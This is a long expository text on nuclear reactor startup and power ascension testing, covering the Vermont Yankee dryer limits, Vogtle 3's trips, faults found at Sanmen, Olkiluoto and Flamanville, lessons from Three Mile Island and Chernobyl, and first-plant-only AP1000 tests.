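Suppose the calculated stress is 9,000 pounds per square inch at 105 percent of the old limit and 10,500 at 107.5 percent. Both are below Level 2. But the stress has risen by a sixth in one step, and if it keeps rising at that rate it will be 12,250 at 110 percent, which is above Level 2, and about 14,300 at 112.5 percent, which is above Level 1. The sensible decision is to stop at 107.5 percent and find the source of the resonance. The gap between the two levels lets the operators make this decision before the dryer is in danger.

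The gauges were on the steam pipes, so the limits depended on how accurately a model could estimate the stress in the dryer. If a reading exceeded the Level 1 curve, Entergy had to resolve the uncertainties in its analysis and send the NRC evidence that the dryer was sound before raising power further. Early in the power increase, a reading from one of the pipes reached a limit, and the operators paused while engineers reanalyzed the dryer. The plant took about two months to reach its new maximum power. The NRC attached similar conditions to later uprates at other boiling-water reactors, such as Hope Creek in New Jersey.

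### Should the operator certify its own results?

The best argument for letting the operator decide is that its staff and the plant's designers know the most about the reactor. They wrote the predictions, watched the tests, and can ask the person who installed a valve why it is slow. A regulator with a few days to review the file will mostly read their conclusions. ASNR described its checks between plateaus as spot checks, so the French system also relies heavily on what the operator reports.

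Something other than the regulator slowed Flamanville 3's startup, which weakens the argument about speed. The plant took 467 days to get from first criticality to full power, while Vogtle 3 took 84. ASNR spent about 20 of those 467 days considering EDF's two requests to raise power, if one uses the earlier date for the second request. EDF then took until April to use the consent it had received in January. The 20 days exclude the time EDF's engineers spent preparing the files, although they would have needed much of the same information for their own reviews.

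The operator lacks independence because delays cost it money. Vogtle 3 was about seven years late when it started up. If electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, a plant of its size loses about $1 million in sales each day it is idle. The managers who approved the results at each plateau worked for a company that bore this kind of cost. They may well have made every decision correctly, but the public could not easily tell from a one-page letter.

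An internal committee such as EDF's helps a little, because its members need not report to the person in charge of the schedule, but they still work for the same company. An outside regulator has less reason to hurry. To persuade it, the operator has to write down its unresolved problems while it can still act on them.

That only works if the operator tracks its problems well. In its report on 2025, ASNR judged that EDF had conducted the startup tests well, but it expected significant improvements in how the Flamanville site handled deviations from requirements. The list of uncorrected faults that EDF includes in its applications depends on that process.

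The NRC had reviewed and approved the uprate at Quad Cities, and the dryers still broke. A second signature would not have helped, because neither the company nor the NRC had the measurements that would have revealed the problem. I would therefore give choosing the measurements and limits priority over choosing who signs, at least for failures that nobody has seen before.

Vermont Yankee's waiting period was a compromise on the second question. The plant did not need NRC approval for each power increase, so a slow reviewer could not delay it indefinitely, but NRC staff saw the data before power rose and had four days to object. This review was useful only if the agency had people who could interpret data from 32 strain gauges in four days, including over a weekend.

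## What startup tests have caught and what they have missed

Vogtle 3's startup in 2023 is well documented because Southern Nuclear had to report every unplanned reactor trip to the NRC within four hours. Some faults turned up earlier, between fuel loading in October 2022 and first criticality. Pipes in the automatic depressurization system vibrated because the builders had left out some supports. Steven Roetger, an analyst for Georgia's utility regulator, testified that the problem affected two of the system's four paths, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Southern Nuclear also asked the NRC to change its license so that it could repair a valve in the emergency water supply.

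The reactor had five unplanned trips in the 147 days between first criticality on March 6, 2023, and commercial operation on July 31. The NRC looks more closely at an operating plant that has more than three unplanned trips in 7,000 hours of running, or nearly ten months.

| Date in 2023 | Power at the trip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | 18% | Two coolant pumps stopped when their power supply failed to switch over |
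| April 10 | 18% | Voltage to the coolant pumps fell during generator tests |
| May 2 | 14%, after a turbine trip from 75% | Operators tripped the reactor by hand after losing feedwater |
| July 9 | 45% | A false water-level signal tripped the turbine, and the coolant pumps lost power |
| July 21 | 32% | Voltage to the coolant pumps fell and they slowed down |

### What went wrong at Vogtle 3

In four of the five trips, the coolant pumps lost voltage, and the protection system dropped the control rods because a pump or the water was moving too slowly. The March 15 trip began in the generator's excitation system, which supplies current to the generator's magnets. A protective relay tripped, and the electrical buses feeding two of the pumps did not transfer to another source, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 15, 2023* (2023). For the April 10 trip, the NRC's *Event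 Notification Report for April 11, 2023* (2023) mentions only the falling voltage and the generator tests.

Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-004-00* (2023) traces the May 2 trip to a construction mistake. Manufacturers often cover pipe openings with metal plates, called shipping flanges, before transport. At Vogtle 3, workers had left these plates in the pipes that drain water from the feedwater heaters to the condenser. Water had to take a bypass, so the bypass valves opened and closed more often than usual until one failed. The water level rose in some of the heaters, three lines of heaters shut off automatically, and the operators tripped the turbine from 75 percent power. The jolt shook loose dirt that had collected in the pipes, and the dirt clogged the strainers in front of all three main feedwater pumps. The reactor was down to 14 percent power when the operators tripped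 it.

Someone looking into the pipes could have found the plates before fuel loading. Hot functional testing was less likely to reveal them, because the plant makes too little steam at that stage to send much water through the drains. Even at power, the bypass hid the blockage for a while. The plant had already been through its tests at 25 and 50 percent.

On July 9 the team was running the full load rejection test, which the reactor should get through without a trip. The turbine's intercept valves closed to stop it from speeding up, then opened and closed repeatedly to control its speed, as designed. Each time, the pressure changed in the moisture separator reheater, a vessel that dries and reheats steam partway through the turbine. The vessel's level gauge compares two pressures, and a difference of 10 kilopascals registers as about a meter of water. The pressure in the drain tank below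 lagged behind the pressure in the vessel, so the gauge showed a high water level that did not exist. The control logic tripped the turbine to protect it from water, and the coolant pumps, which were running on the turbine's generator, lost power.

Southern Nuclear's *Licensee Event Report 2023-005-00* (2023) attributes the trip to the turbine trip logic, which did not allow for these pressure changes. Engineers corrected the logic in software. Westinghouse's procedure starts this test at full power, so power had probably fallen to the report's 45 percent by the time of the trip. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Roetger told a hearing that month that the plant had since passed a load rejection test.

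In June, Georgia Power moved Vogtle 3's start of service to July because Southern Nuclear had found a degraded seal in the plant's generator, S&P Global (2023) reported. About 95 percent of the power ascension testing was complete by then. The seal was unrelated to the reactor. Large generators are often filled with hydrogen, which carries heat away well, and seals around the shaft keep it in. On May 24, Southern Company's chief executive, Chris Womack, had still expected the plant to be in service by the end of June. S&P Global quoted him the day after the plant reached the 90 percent plateau.

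In all five trips the safety systems worked normally and the operators stabilized the plant. But William Jacobs, who monitored the project for the state, criticized "avoidable plant trips" in testimony quoted in ENR's *Long Delayed Vogtle Nuclear Unit Goes Online* (2023). He blamed turbine and reactor trips on wiring errors, designs that workers had not installed, turbine control valves and the forgotten flanges. The testimony's cover letter, the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia Power Company's Vogtle Units 3 and 4 Construction Monitoring* (2023), is dated June 22, so his criticism came before the two trips in July.

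Jacobs's criticism is fair for the flanges and the wiring, which better inspection should have caught, but it is harder to apply to the generator seal or the level gauge. Georgia Power attributed several startup problems to the "First of A-Kind" secondary side, meaning the steam and turbine systems. Vogtle's turbine came from a different manufacturer than the ones at Sanmen, so the Chinese startups could not have exposed all of its faults.

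### Should Southern Nuclear have found the July fault sooner?

By July 9 the reactor had already tripped twice because its coolant pumps lost power. Yet Southern Nuclear entered "None" under previous similar events in the July 9 report. That is defensible if "similar" means having the same cause, because neither earlier trip involved the level gauge, and at 18 percent power the steam system was far from the conditions that made the gauge misread.

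The other large tests before July probably could not have exposed the fault in the gauge either. The test of the rapid power reduction system only simulated a loss of load, so the turbine's valves did not go through the same cycle. NRC inspectors watched a deliberate plant trip from full power in the spring, but the turbine had to stop during that test anyway, so a false stop signal would have changed nothing. The load changes of 10 percent at lower plateaus were too small to make the intercept valves slam shut. The load rejection test was meant to find faults of this kind, and it found this one.

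But reviewers could also have grouped the trips by their effect on the reactor. The July 9 trip was the third in which the coolant pumps lost voltage after a problem with the turbine or generator. The March and April trips were a reason to ask what else could cut off the pumps, and in particular what could trip the turbine while the plant was separated from the grid. An engineer going through the turbine trip signals might then have asked how each instrument would behave in a load rejection. Finding the gauge this way would have taken some luck, since a turbine has many trip signals and the designers had presumably already considered them.

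The July 21 trip slightly strengthens the case for a broader review. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 21, 2023* (2023), the pumps slowed because their voltage was decaying during power ascension testing, but the report gives no cause for the voltage loss. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 09, 2023* (2023) was just as brief, and the false level signal appeared only in the full report two months later. So the two July trips may have had quite different causes.

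### Vogtle 4

Southern Nuclear could apply these lessons at Vogtle 4, where hot functional testing took 42 days, from March 20 to May 1, 2023, compared with about three months at Unit 3. Georgia Power attributed the shorter time to better test procedures, the timing of an electrical outage and the use of the auxiliary boiler, which supplies steam when the reactor cannot. At Unit 3, that boiler had tripped during precritical testing, and operators had to actuate the protection system by hand, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for January 14, 2023* (2023).

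The motor of one of Unit 4's four coolant pumps then failed during testing, and workers replaced the pump with a spare already on site. World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 4 start-up moved to 2024* (2023) reported the resulting delay. In February 2024 Georgia Power announced another delay because pipes in the cooling system were vibrating much as they had at Unit 3, a problem the company had known about for a year.

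Unit 4 went critical on February 14, 2024 and entered service 75 days later, on April 29, taking about half as long as Unit 3. It was probably faster mostly because Southern Nuclear had already encountered and fixed many of the same faults, although a comparison of two units cannot separate this from the crew's greater experience or from luck.

### Faults at Sanmen after fuel loading

The Chinese startups in 2018 found another set of faults, mostly in instruments, controls and procedures. At Sanmen 1, operators noticed noise and some vibration in the control room as power rose, and the noise disappeared when power fell. The designer traced it to steam flowing through the main pipes, which passed the vibration into the building. MDEP reported that the pipes were well within their limits and that the noise at full power complied with the regulations.

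No test without fuel could have produced that noise, because it takes a lot of steam. Finding it also helped later plants. In 2019, Southern Nuclear got permission to move the branch pipes for Vogtle's relief valves and to use a different type of valve on them. Both units were still under construction, which made the work much easier.

Sanmen 1 also had a fault in its diverse actuation system, a backup that can start safety equipment if the main protection system fails. One of its signals should start the flow of emergency water when the level in the pressurizer gets too low. Technicians had calibrated the level instrument for the cold hydrostatic test. At operating temperature, water in the pressurizer is about 40 percent less dense than cold water, so the same depth gives a different pressure reading. Engineers had prepared a change to the instrument's scale, but nobody had made it, and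 the signal was inoperable.

This fault is more worrying than the noise because a backup signal does nothing in normal operation, so the plant could have run for years without anyone noticing the problem. The operators found it during startup, but a check of unfinished engineering changes should have caught it before fuel loading.

During a test at Sanmen 2 in which operators shut the plant down from outside the control room, the feedwater valves malfunctioned and the steam generators lost their feedwater. The crew restored it from the remote workstation and completed the test. The plant passed, but the test exposed a control fault whose cause the designer had not yet found when the regulators wrote their report. The NRC recommended that regulators watch for this problem at later units, and its inspectors observed the same test at Vogtle 3.

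Another fault at Sanmen 2 was in the written procedure for the battery-backed power system. When operators followed it, they cut off the power and set off safety equipment. The plant's owner rewrote the procedure and retrained the crews.

Some repairs involved changing a limit. At both Sanmen units, the boron concentration in the emergency water tanks fell below the licensed minimum. The designer fixed some minor problems in the system, but also concluded that the limit left too little room for normal operation and revised it. Later plants adopted both changes. Revising the limit may well have been right, but an outside reviewer should check such decisions, since they make a plant acceptable partly by changing the requirement.

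### Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3

Olkiluoto 3 reached full power 283 days after first criticality on December 21, 2021. TVO found the plant's most serious fault just after that, in October 2022. The impellers, the rotating parts that push the water, had cracked in all four main feedwater pumps. The cracks may have started at lower power, but they became visible only when workers opened the pumps for inspection. The plant began regular production in April 2023, nearly 16 months after first criticality.

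The 467 days that Flamanville 3 took to reach full power included a shutdown from June 2025 into the autumn. EDF stopped the reactor, which had not yet gone above 80 percent power, to repair pressurizer safety valves that had leaked during testing. These valves protect the reactor coolant system from excessive pressure, so they matter more to safety than a feedwater pump does.

### What a short startup can show

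Most of the faults described so far would recur whenever the plant returned to the same condition. For example, a blocked drain stays blocked, and a gauge that misreads during one load rejection will misread during the next. Raising power in steps is a good way to find such faults because testing the plant once at each condition may be enough.

Startup testing puts a plant in each operating condition only briefly. By July 31, 2023, Vogtle 3 had generated a little over 800,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as it produces in 30 days at its full output of 1,100 megawatts. Georgia Power expects the plant to run for 60 to 80 years. Damage that takes two years to develop will usually be too small to see after a month.

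A fault that occurs only some of the time is also easy to miss. If a valve sticks on average once in 50 openings and the startup tests open it five times, the chance of seeing it stick at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. If the sticking causes harm only when an unrelated fault is also present, and that fault is present on one day in a hundred, the chance of seeing both together during the tests is about one in a thousand.

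A flow control valve at Vogtle 3 failed in the open position in 2024, about a year after the reactor's startup. The reactor tripped, and the operators started safety equipment by hand. The NRC concluded that Southern Nuclear could not have foreseen or prevented the failure.

On April 8, 2023, two days before the second trip at Vogtle, Palo Verde 1 in Arizona lost its coolant pumps at full power. It had been in service since 1986. The turbine lost hydraulic pressure and tripped. The generator's breakers should have opened automatically but did not, so the operators opened them. Two electrical buses then failed to transfer to another supply, according to the NRC. The failed transfer resembles the failure at Vogtle on March 15. Decades of operation had not ruled out this failure at Palo Verde, so a clean startup would not have ruled it out at Vogtle either.

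### Slow wear at Taishan 1

Taishan 1 in southern China was the first EPR to start up. It went critical in June 2018 and entered commercial operation that December. In October 2020, during its second fuel cycle, radioactive gases began to increase in the reactor coolant, which meant that some fuel rods were leaking.

China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment said in June 2021 that about five of the more than 60,000 rods had damaged cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. This was within the plant's operating limits, and the ministry reported no release to the environment. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July to investigate and did not restart it for about a year. The French regulator, ASN, which needed to know whether Flamanville 3 was at risk, later linked the leaks to broken springs in the grids that hold the rods in place. A loosely held rod vibrates in the flowing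 water and rubs against the grid until its cladding wears through.

The cladding is a little less than 0.6 millimeters thick. If steady rubbing takes 600 days to wear through it, the cladding loses about a micrometer a day. After 60 days at full power, it would have lost only a tenth of its thickness. The tests for damaged fuel at 25 and 100 percent power would not detect this wear, because they measure radioactivity in the water and none would have escaped yet.

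Holding longer at each plateau would have helped very little. Engineers could find this kind of wear by examining the fuel at the first refueling, or by measuring vibration in the core during startup and calculating its effects over several years. For that calculation, they would still have had to anticipate the broken springs. EDF was able to order strengthened assemblies for part of Flamanville 3's first core because Taishan had started up six years earlier.

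### A rare combination at Three Mile Island 2

About half the core of Three Mile Island 2, a pressurized-water reactor in Pennsylvania, melted on March 28, 1979. The reactor had first gone critical exactly a year earlier and had been in commercial operation for 88 days.

The presidential commission led by John Kemeny described the sequence of the Three Mile Island accident in *The Need for Change* (1979). The main feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine and reactor tripped. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving electricity to open it. Reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators, believing the system was too full,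 cut back the emergency water that would have kept the core covered. Someone had also left valves in the emergency feedwater lines closed, and the operators did not discover this for eight minutes.

A power ascension test could reproduce the loss of feedwater and open the relief valve, but it was very unlikely to combine a stuck valve, a misleading light and closed emergency valves. The NRC's current guidance would also forbid a team from deliberately setting up this combination, because it would put the plant outside its accident analysis.

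Still, startup testing had revealed a problem with the valve. On March 29, 1978, the day after first criticality, an electrical failure opened it while the reactor was at almost no power, and the operators had no direct way to see its position. The owner responded by installing the light, but it did not show the valve's actual position either.

The rest of the program also had problems. According to NRC (1978) records, by April 23 the plant was in the stage between 15 and 40 percent power and had produced about 4,000 megawatt-hours, equal to only 20 hours at its highest output so far. That day the reactor tripped and several steam safety valves failed to close properly, which cooled the reactor too fast. Replacing the valves took months. The schedule had made no explicit allowance for delays, although its planners expected problems.

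An even clearer warning came in September 1977 from Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and was still in its startup program. The reactor was at 9 percent power when a relief valve stuck open after a loss of feedwater. The pressurizer level rose and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed off the line. The fuel was undamaged, partly because a new core at 9 percent power has little decay heat.

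Low power had therefore limited the harm, as it should, and the event had exposed nearly the whole sequence. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wanted the company to send operators clearer instructions about when to stop the emergency water, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The Davis-Besse crew learned from the event, but other owners of the same design, who could have used the lesson most, did not get it.

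### A postponed test at Chernobyl 4

Chernobyl 4 entered service around the end of 1983, before anyone had shown that its slowing turbine could power the pumps for the minute or so that the diesel generators needed to take over. Tests of this at the station in 1982, 1984 and 1985 failed or produced no usable results. The operators were trying again on the night of April 26, 1986, in the low-power conditions described earlier.

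Finishing the test during commissioning would have been safer. A new core holds fewer fission products, and in this type of reactor it also contained extra neutron absorbers, which operators removed as the fuel aged. Without them, steam forming in the core raised k more strongly. By 1986 the team was therefore running a startup test on a reactor that had become more hazardous and less stable. The reactor's design and the way the crew ran it were the main causes of the explosion, and the delay alone did not cause it. But a safety feature that a plant needs from its first day should work before the plant enters service, and an owner who postpones the test may have to run it later under worse conditions.

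Startup tests had also found another fault in the reactor's design. Each control rod had a section of graphite below its neutron absorber. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs neutrons more strongly than graphite, so k could rise there for the first few seconds of a reactor trip. *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, says that physicists measured this effect in 1983 during the startup of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania, a reactor of the same type. The designers told other plants about it and said that they would change the rods, but they had not done so at Chernobyl when an operator pressed the shutdown button at 1:23 a.m.

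## Tests done only on the first plant

The fault that physicists measured at Ignalina 1 was in the design of the control rods, so every reactor with the same rods had it. The missing pipe supports at Vogtle 3 were a construction mistake, and finding them revealed nothing about other plants. Some startup tests measure a property of the design, such as whether water will circulate around a loop of pipes without a pump. Others check how well the builders made one unit, such as whether its wires go to the right terminals. The owner of a later plant of the same design can rely on the first plant's circulation test but still has to check the new plant's wiring.

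Many tests check both the design and the construction of a plant. A natural circulation test shows that the loop has the right shape, but it could also reveal a rag that a worker left in the pipe. An owner who relies on the first plant's result instead of repeating the test needs another way to check for objects left in the pipes.

A first-plant-only test is done on the first unit of a standard design, and owners of later units may skip it if they show that the result applies to their units. To skip a first-three-plant test, they need results from three units. US rules require designers to demonstrate new safety features before licensing, and Westinghouse had tested the AP1000's passive safety systems on test rigs for a smaller design, the AP600. Sanmen 1, the first AP1000, was the first complete plant in which these systems could be tested.

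### The AP1000's nine special tests

The crew at Sanmen 1 ran all seven first-plant-only tests and both first-three-plant tests. The crews at Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 repeated the first-three-plant tests. The last column, from MDEP's *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021), shows when the NRC excused Vogtle 3 and 4 from each test.

| Test | Plants | What it measures | Vogtle excused |
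|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration inside the reactor vessel | First | How the internal structures move in flowing water | January 22, 2019 |
| Heating of the refueling water tank | First | How heat from the passive heat exchanger spreads through the tank around it | January 22, 2019 |
| Core makeup tank recirculation and draining | First three | Whether the tanks supply emergency water without pumps | January 22, 2019 |
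| Depressurization blowdown | First three | How the valves release coolant, and the pressure this puts on the tank wall | October 22, 2019 |
| Natural circulation, passive heat exchanger | First | Heat removed with the coolant pumps off | December 10, 2019 |
| Natural circulation, steam generators | First | The same, using the steam generators | December 10, 2019 |
| Misaligned control rod | First | Effect on the power distribution and the instruments | December 10, 2019 |
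| Load following | First | Whether power can follow daily demand without changes in boron | December 10, 2019 |
| Pressurizer surge line | First | Layers of hot and cold water in the pipe to the pressurizer, and how far the pipe moves | January 2, 2020 |

The four tests approved in December 2019 take place during startup. The other five come before fuel loading.

### Natural circulation through the passive heat exchanger

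The first-plant-only test of this exchanger resembles the preoperational test, except that the core contains fuel. The operators stop the coolant pumps and open a valve at the exchanger's outlet.

Water that has cooled in the exchanger is denser than the hot water rising toward it, and the difference in weight pushes the water around the loop. Friction increases with roughly the square of the flow, so the flow settles where the two balance:

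H × (Δρ/ρ) = R × Q²

H is the height over which the densities differ, Δρ/ρ is the fractional difference in density, Q is the flow, and R is the resistance of the pipes. Southern Nuclear used an R of 3.085 × 10⁻⁶ in its supporting analysis, with height in feet and flow in gallons per minute, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. If the cold water is 10 percent denser over a height of 25 feet, the driving force is the weight of 2.5 feet of water, and the flow settles at about 900 gallons (3,400 liters) per minute. A large coolant pump produces a force equal to a few hundred feet of water. Because the driving force is so small, the flow depends heavily on the layout of the pipes, but that layout should be the same at every plant that follows the same drawings.

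To pass, the exchanger must remove at least as much heat as the safety analysis method predicts for the temperatures measured during the test. Southern Nuclear concluded that the exchanger at Sanmen 1 passed. Rankin (2019), in *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4*, describes how NRC staff checked that claim. They noticed that the company's list of components common to both plants left out the valves that start the flow. The omission mattered because those valves provide most of the resistance when the flow begins. The company said on a call that the valves came from the same specification, and the staff accepted this.

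### Recirculation through the core makeup tanks

An AP1000 has two core makeup tanks, each holding at least 2,487 cubic feet (70 cubic meters) of cold, borated water above the core. A normally open pipe connects the top of each tank to the reactor coolant system, which keeps the tank at reactor pressure. When valves below the tank open, cold water sinks into the reactor vessel and hot water rises to replace it.

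Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment* describes the test, which takes place during hot functional testing with the coolant at 530°F (277°C) or hotter. The team simulates a safety signal that opens the valves and stops the coolant pumps. They measure the flow from each tank and compare it with a range that Westinghouse calculated using the highest and lowest expected pipe resistance.

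Westinghouse's computer model divides the tank into sections and assumes that the water in each one mixes completely. This is a known weakness, because in a real tank a hot layer sits on top of the cold water and expands downward. The engineers used more sections to reduce the error. They also calculated how long half the tank's water would take to circulate, and compared that with the time the hot layer took to reach a thermometer halfway down.

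The second part of the test begins after the tank's water has warmed to at least 350°F (177°C). The team reheats the reactor coolant system and opens a depressurization path so that the plant loses coolant. The tank should switch from circulating to draining, and its level gauges must keep working because they trigger later stages of depressurization. At Sanmen 1, less coolant escaped through the valves than the model had predicted. After engineers adjusted the model, it agreed with the tests at both Sanmen units. The agreement at Sanmen 1 meant little because they had adjusted the model to fit that plant, but Sanmen 2 provided a partial check.

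Three similar results are good evidence that the tanks work consistently, but weak evidence that other plants will install them correctly. If one plant in five had a badly installed tank, three plants in a row would all pass about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Each AP1000 crew therefore measures the resistance of its own tank pipes and how fast the tanks drain when cold.

### A deliberately misaligned control rod

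The team runs this test at 30 to 50 percent power, after xenon has leveled off. They insert one control rod to the limit of misalignment in the safety analysis, then all the way, and then return it to its group. This imitates a rod that has fallen into the core. Next, with the nearby rods at their lowest permitted position, they pull one rod fully out to imitate one that pressure has ejected. A real ejection would take a fraction of a second, but the team withdraws the rod slowly and adjusts the boron to keep total power constant.

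The results show whether the instruments can detect a misplaced rod and whether engineers can predict how unevenly the rod spreads the power. The team uses neutron detectors inside and outside the reactor vessel, and thermometers above the fuel. At Sanmen 1, the power distribution stayed within its limits and matched the predictions. One reading needed an explanation because the total signal from one outside detector channel was lower after the crew had withdrawn a rod than at the start. Rankin reported that Westinghouse judged the response acceptable and the NRC agreed.

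This result should also hold for plants with the same core, rods and detector positions. It can't rule out a badly wired detector at a later plant, but the ordinary calibrations at each plateau should reveal one.

### How Vogtle came to skip all nine

Vogtle's license application already included controls for using test results from earlier AP1000s, according to NRC's *Initial Test Programs*. Even so, Southern Nuclear first planned to run the nine tests itself. The first of its four requests to skip them came in August 2018, after the Chinese crews had finished the preoperational ones.

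Southern Nuclear's main argument was that Westinghouse controlled the design of the relevant systems at every unit. Westinghouse reviewed the changes that had been made at just one site and found none that would affect the test results. Southern Nuclear also considered the grid frequency, which is 50 cycles per second in China and 60 in the United States. Pump speed normally depends on that frequency, and a different speed would change the vibration inside the reactor vessel. But the AP1000's coolant pumps have their own frequency converters, which supply power at 60 cycles per second in both countries.

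In a January 2012 letter, the NRC had asked Southern Nuclear to compare quality assurance at the Chinese plants with its own, for both construction and testing. The company compared the Chinese rules with Appendix B and reviewed the test procedures line by line. It answered that it did not need to validate the construction program, because the tests were about the design. This argument is only partly convincing. If workers at Sanmen had installed a pipe wider than the drawings showed, water would have circulated better there than in a correctly built plant. The company also gave a stronger answer, that the Chinese units used the same acceptance criteria for pipe resistance, tank volume and height as Vogtle's ITAAC.

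Southern Nuclear had also supported its first request by promising that Vogtle would still run the preoperational natural circulation test on the passive heat exchanger. In September 2019, less than eight months after the NRC approved that request, the company asked to drop this test too. It proposed instead to measure the resistance of the exchanger's pipes during the test with the coolant pumps running.

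NRC staff noted that dropping the test was inconsistent with Regulatory Guide 1.68 and considered the plan as an alternative. They agreed that the resistance measurement would be representative once natural circulation was established. Southern Nuclear also relied on the startup test at Sanmen 1 in China, which had already justified skipping the first-plant-only test, so one result now supported dropping two tests at Vogtle. Each request was reasonable by itself, but together they left less direct evidence from Vogtle about the exchanger it would depend on.

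### The regulators' 21 conditions

MDEP had published 21 conditions for using another plant's test result. In 2021 its AP1000 group compared them with what had happened at Vogtle. The group judged that the case clearly met 11 conditions, partly met two and failed three. Four others did not apply, and the group listed the remaining one as both met and not applicable.

Vogtle met the most important conditions. Southern Nuclear had assessed whether the plants were the same, shown that quality assurance was adequate, and obtained the data it needed. The NRC could read the test reports without the company formally submitting them. Westinghouse had kept the English documents as the controlling versions, which reduced the risk of translation errors.

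Two conditions were only partly met. One was that the tests be witnessed. Southern Nuclear made its decision too late for its staff or the NRC to watch every test, but two of its employees observed preoperational tests at Sanmen 2, others watched the four startup tests from the control room area at Sanmen 1, and NRC inspectors saw several of the nine tests. The other condition was to explain why a test needed doing only once and to analyze its costs and benefits. There was an explanation but no cost-benefit analysis, because US rules do not require one.

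An independent panel should have overseen any test of a critical safety function and reported on whether later plants could use the result, but there was no panel. This is probably the most serious gap, because Westinghouse designed the plant, set the acceptance criteria, analyzed the data and judged whether design changes mattered. Southern Nuclear and the NRC checked the work, but Southern Nuclear stood to save time if later plants could use the result.

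Westinghouse, the vendor, should have provided a statement that addressed unexpected behavior and explained why later plants need not repeat the test. It did not, although its test reports included some of this information.

The third unmet condition was **operator experience**. The NRC did not consider what Vogtle's operators would lose by not running the tests. MDEP's group thought the operators' training and the remaining tests were enough. The two natural circulation tests also supplied data for checking the operators' training simulator, so operators at other plants benefit indirectly.

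The group recommended making the panel optional, softening the requirement for a vendor statement and possibly deleting the condition on operator experience. Some of this is sensible, since an owner cannot appoint a panel for a test that is already over. But the NRC belonged to the group, so it was helping to review its own decision. Relaxing conditions after a case has failed them also makes them less useful for judging the next case.

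The condition that received two verdicts is that tests of manufacturing and installation must always be done on the unit in question. The group considered it inapplicable because all nine tests concerned the design. Testing only the first plant depends on having classified the tests correctly.

### Is it worth repeating the tests?

Repeating a test can wear out the plant. The core makeup tank test sends hot water into cold, thick-walled equipment, which stresses the metal, and the design allows for only five such cycles. The special tests also require a second heat-up and cooldown. Skipping a test saves money only if the test would have found nothing, although MDEP's group said that "it always costs less not to do the test".

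The blowdown test at Sanmen 1 found depressurization valves that did not work as expected, and Vogtle's builders benefited from that discovery without repeating the test. However, pipes in the same system at Vogtle 3 were missing supports. A blowdown test there might not have exposed the problem, but the case shows that two plants with the same design can differ in a system covered by the skipped test.

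Owners of EPRs had similar reasons for testing only one plant, and they handled a doubtful result more cautiously. MDEP's *Technical Report on First-Plant-Only-Tests (FPOT) Considered for EPR* (2018) describes vibration tests inside the reactor vessel at Taishan 1 in 2017. Regulators from Britain, France and Finland attended. The measured vibration of the control rod guide structures exceeded the acceptance criterion. The designer, Framatome, concluded that the weight of the temporary instruments had distorted the reading, and that other EPRs could use the results.

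EDF planned to rely on most of the Taishan results for Flamanville 3 but decided to measure the control rod guides again. This seems a good compromise, since it repeats only the measurements that counted as a pass because of an explanation made after the test. At Olkiluoto 3, TVO repeated the whole program because it had already installed the instruments and could not be sure of getting the Taishan results in time.

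Results reused from the first plant also have the limits of the original tests. The vibration tests at Taishan took place without fuel, so they could not have revealed the fuel rod wear that appeared there later.

### When a design change reopens the question

For the passive heat exchanger, the relevant changes include those to its height, its pipes and valves, and the volume of the surrounding tank. In the earlier example, reducing the height from 25 feet to 20 would cut the flow by about 11 percent. Engineers might reasonably calculate that effect using a model confirmed by the Sanmen test. A new high point where gas could collect would be a stronger reason to repeat the test, because the Sanmen result would not cover it.

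The vibration result would need to be re-examined for a plant with faster coolant pumps or a different support inside the reactor vessel. New fuel, control rods or detector positions could require the same for the misaligned-rod test. Load following also depends on the turbine, and Vogtle's came from a different manufacturer than Sanmen's. That difference probably matters little, because the test was mainly meant to show that the reactor could change power using weakly absorbing "grey" rods instead of boron.

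According to MDEP, future AP1000 owners could potentially skip all nine tests, but they would need dedicated engineering and licensing work to show that the Chinese results represent their plants. Approval in one country does not bind another's regulator, so the NRC's decisions would not apply to the three AP1000s planned in Poland, for example.

New owners need to compare their plants with the Chinese units as well as with Vogtle, the most recent US example, because Vogtle has no results of its own for these tests. Otherwise, changes that each look trivial compared with the previous plant could add up to a design that nobody has tested.

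## Starting reactors that are not cooled by water

The NRC wrote Regulatory Guide 1.68 for water-cooled reactors, but much of the method suits any reactor. Developers of gas-cooled, sodium-cooled or molten-salt reactors can also test equipment before loading fuel, approach criticality in small steps using a 1/M plot, compare measurements with predictions, and hold at each power level until the results have been reviewed. At HTR-10, a small helium-cooled reactor in China, the crew loaded a mixture of fuel balls and plain graphite balls and reached criticality in December 2000, after adding about 16,890 balls.

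Many of the individual tests for water-cooled reactors do not apply to other reactors. A helium-cooled reactor, for example, has no boron in its coolant, no pressurizer and no steam dryer. Each coolant also brings hazards that the guide for water-cooled reactors does not cover.

### One test for each coolant

In **gas-cooled reactors**, the helium coolant cannot boil, so no layer of vapor can form and insulate the fuel. The main limit is the fuel's temperature. Many designs use TRISO fuel, tiny grains of uranium inside layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in the fission products up to about 1,600°C. The test specific to these reactors is a loss of forced cooling, in which the team stops the helium flow and checks that heat escapes through the reactor's walls quickly enough. The team also has to watch for moisture, because water leaking in from a steam generator can raise k and corrode hot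 graphite.

Sodium melts at 98°C, so the crew of a sodium-cooled reactor has to heat the pipes before filling them. It reacts violently with water, so any water left behind by the usual cold hydrostatic test would be dangerous. Because sodium circuits run at low pressure, the crew can check them with gas instead. Sodium is also opaque, so once it covers the core nobody can see whether a fuel assembly is in the right place.

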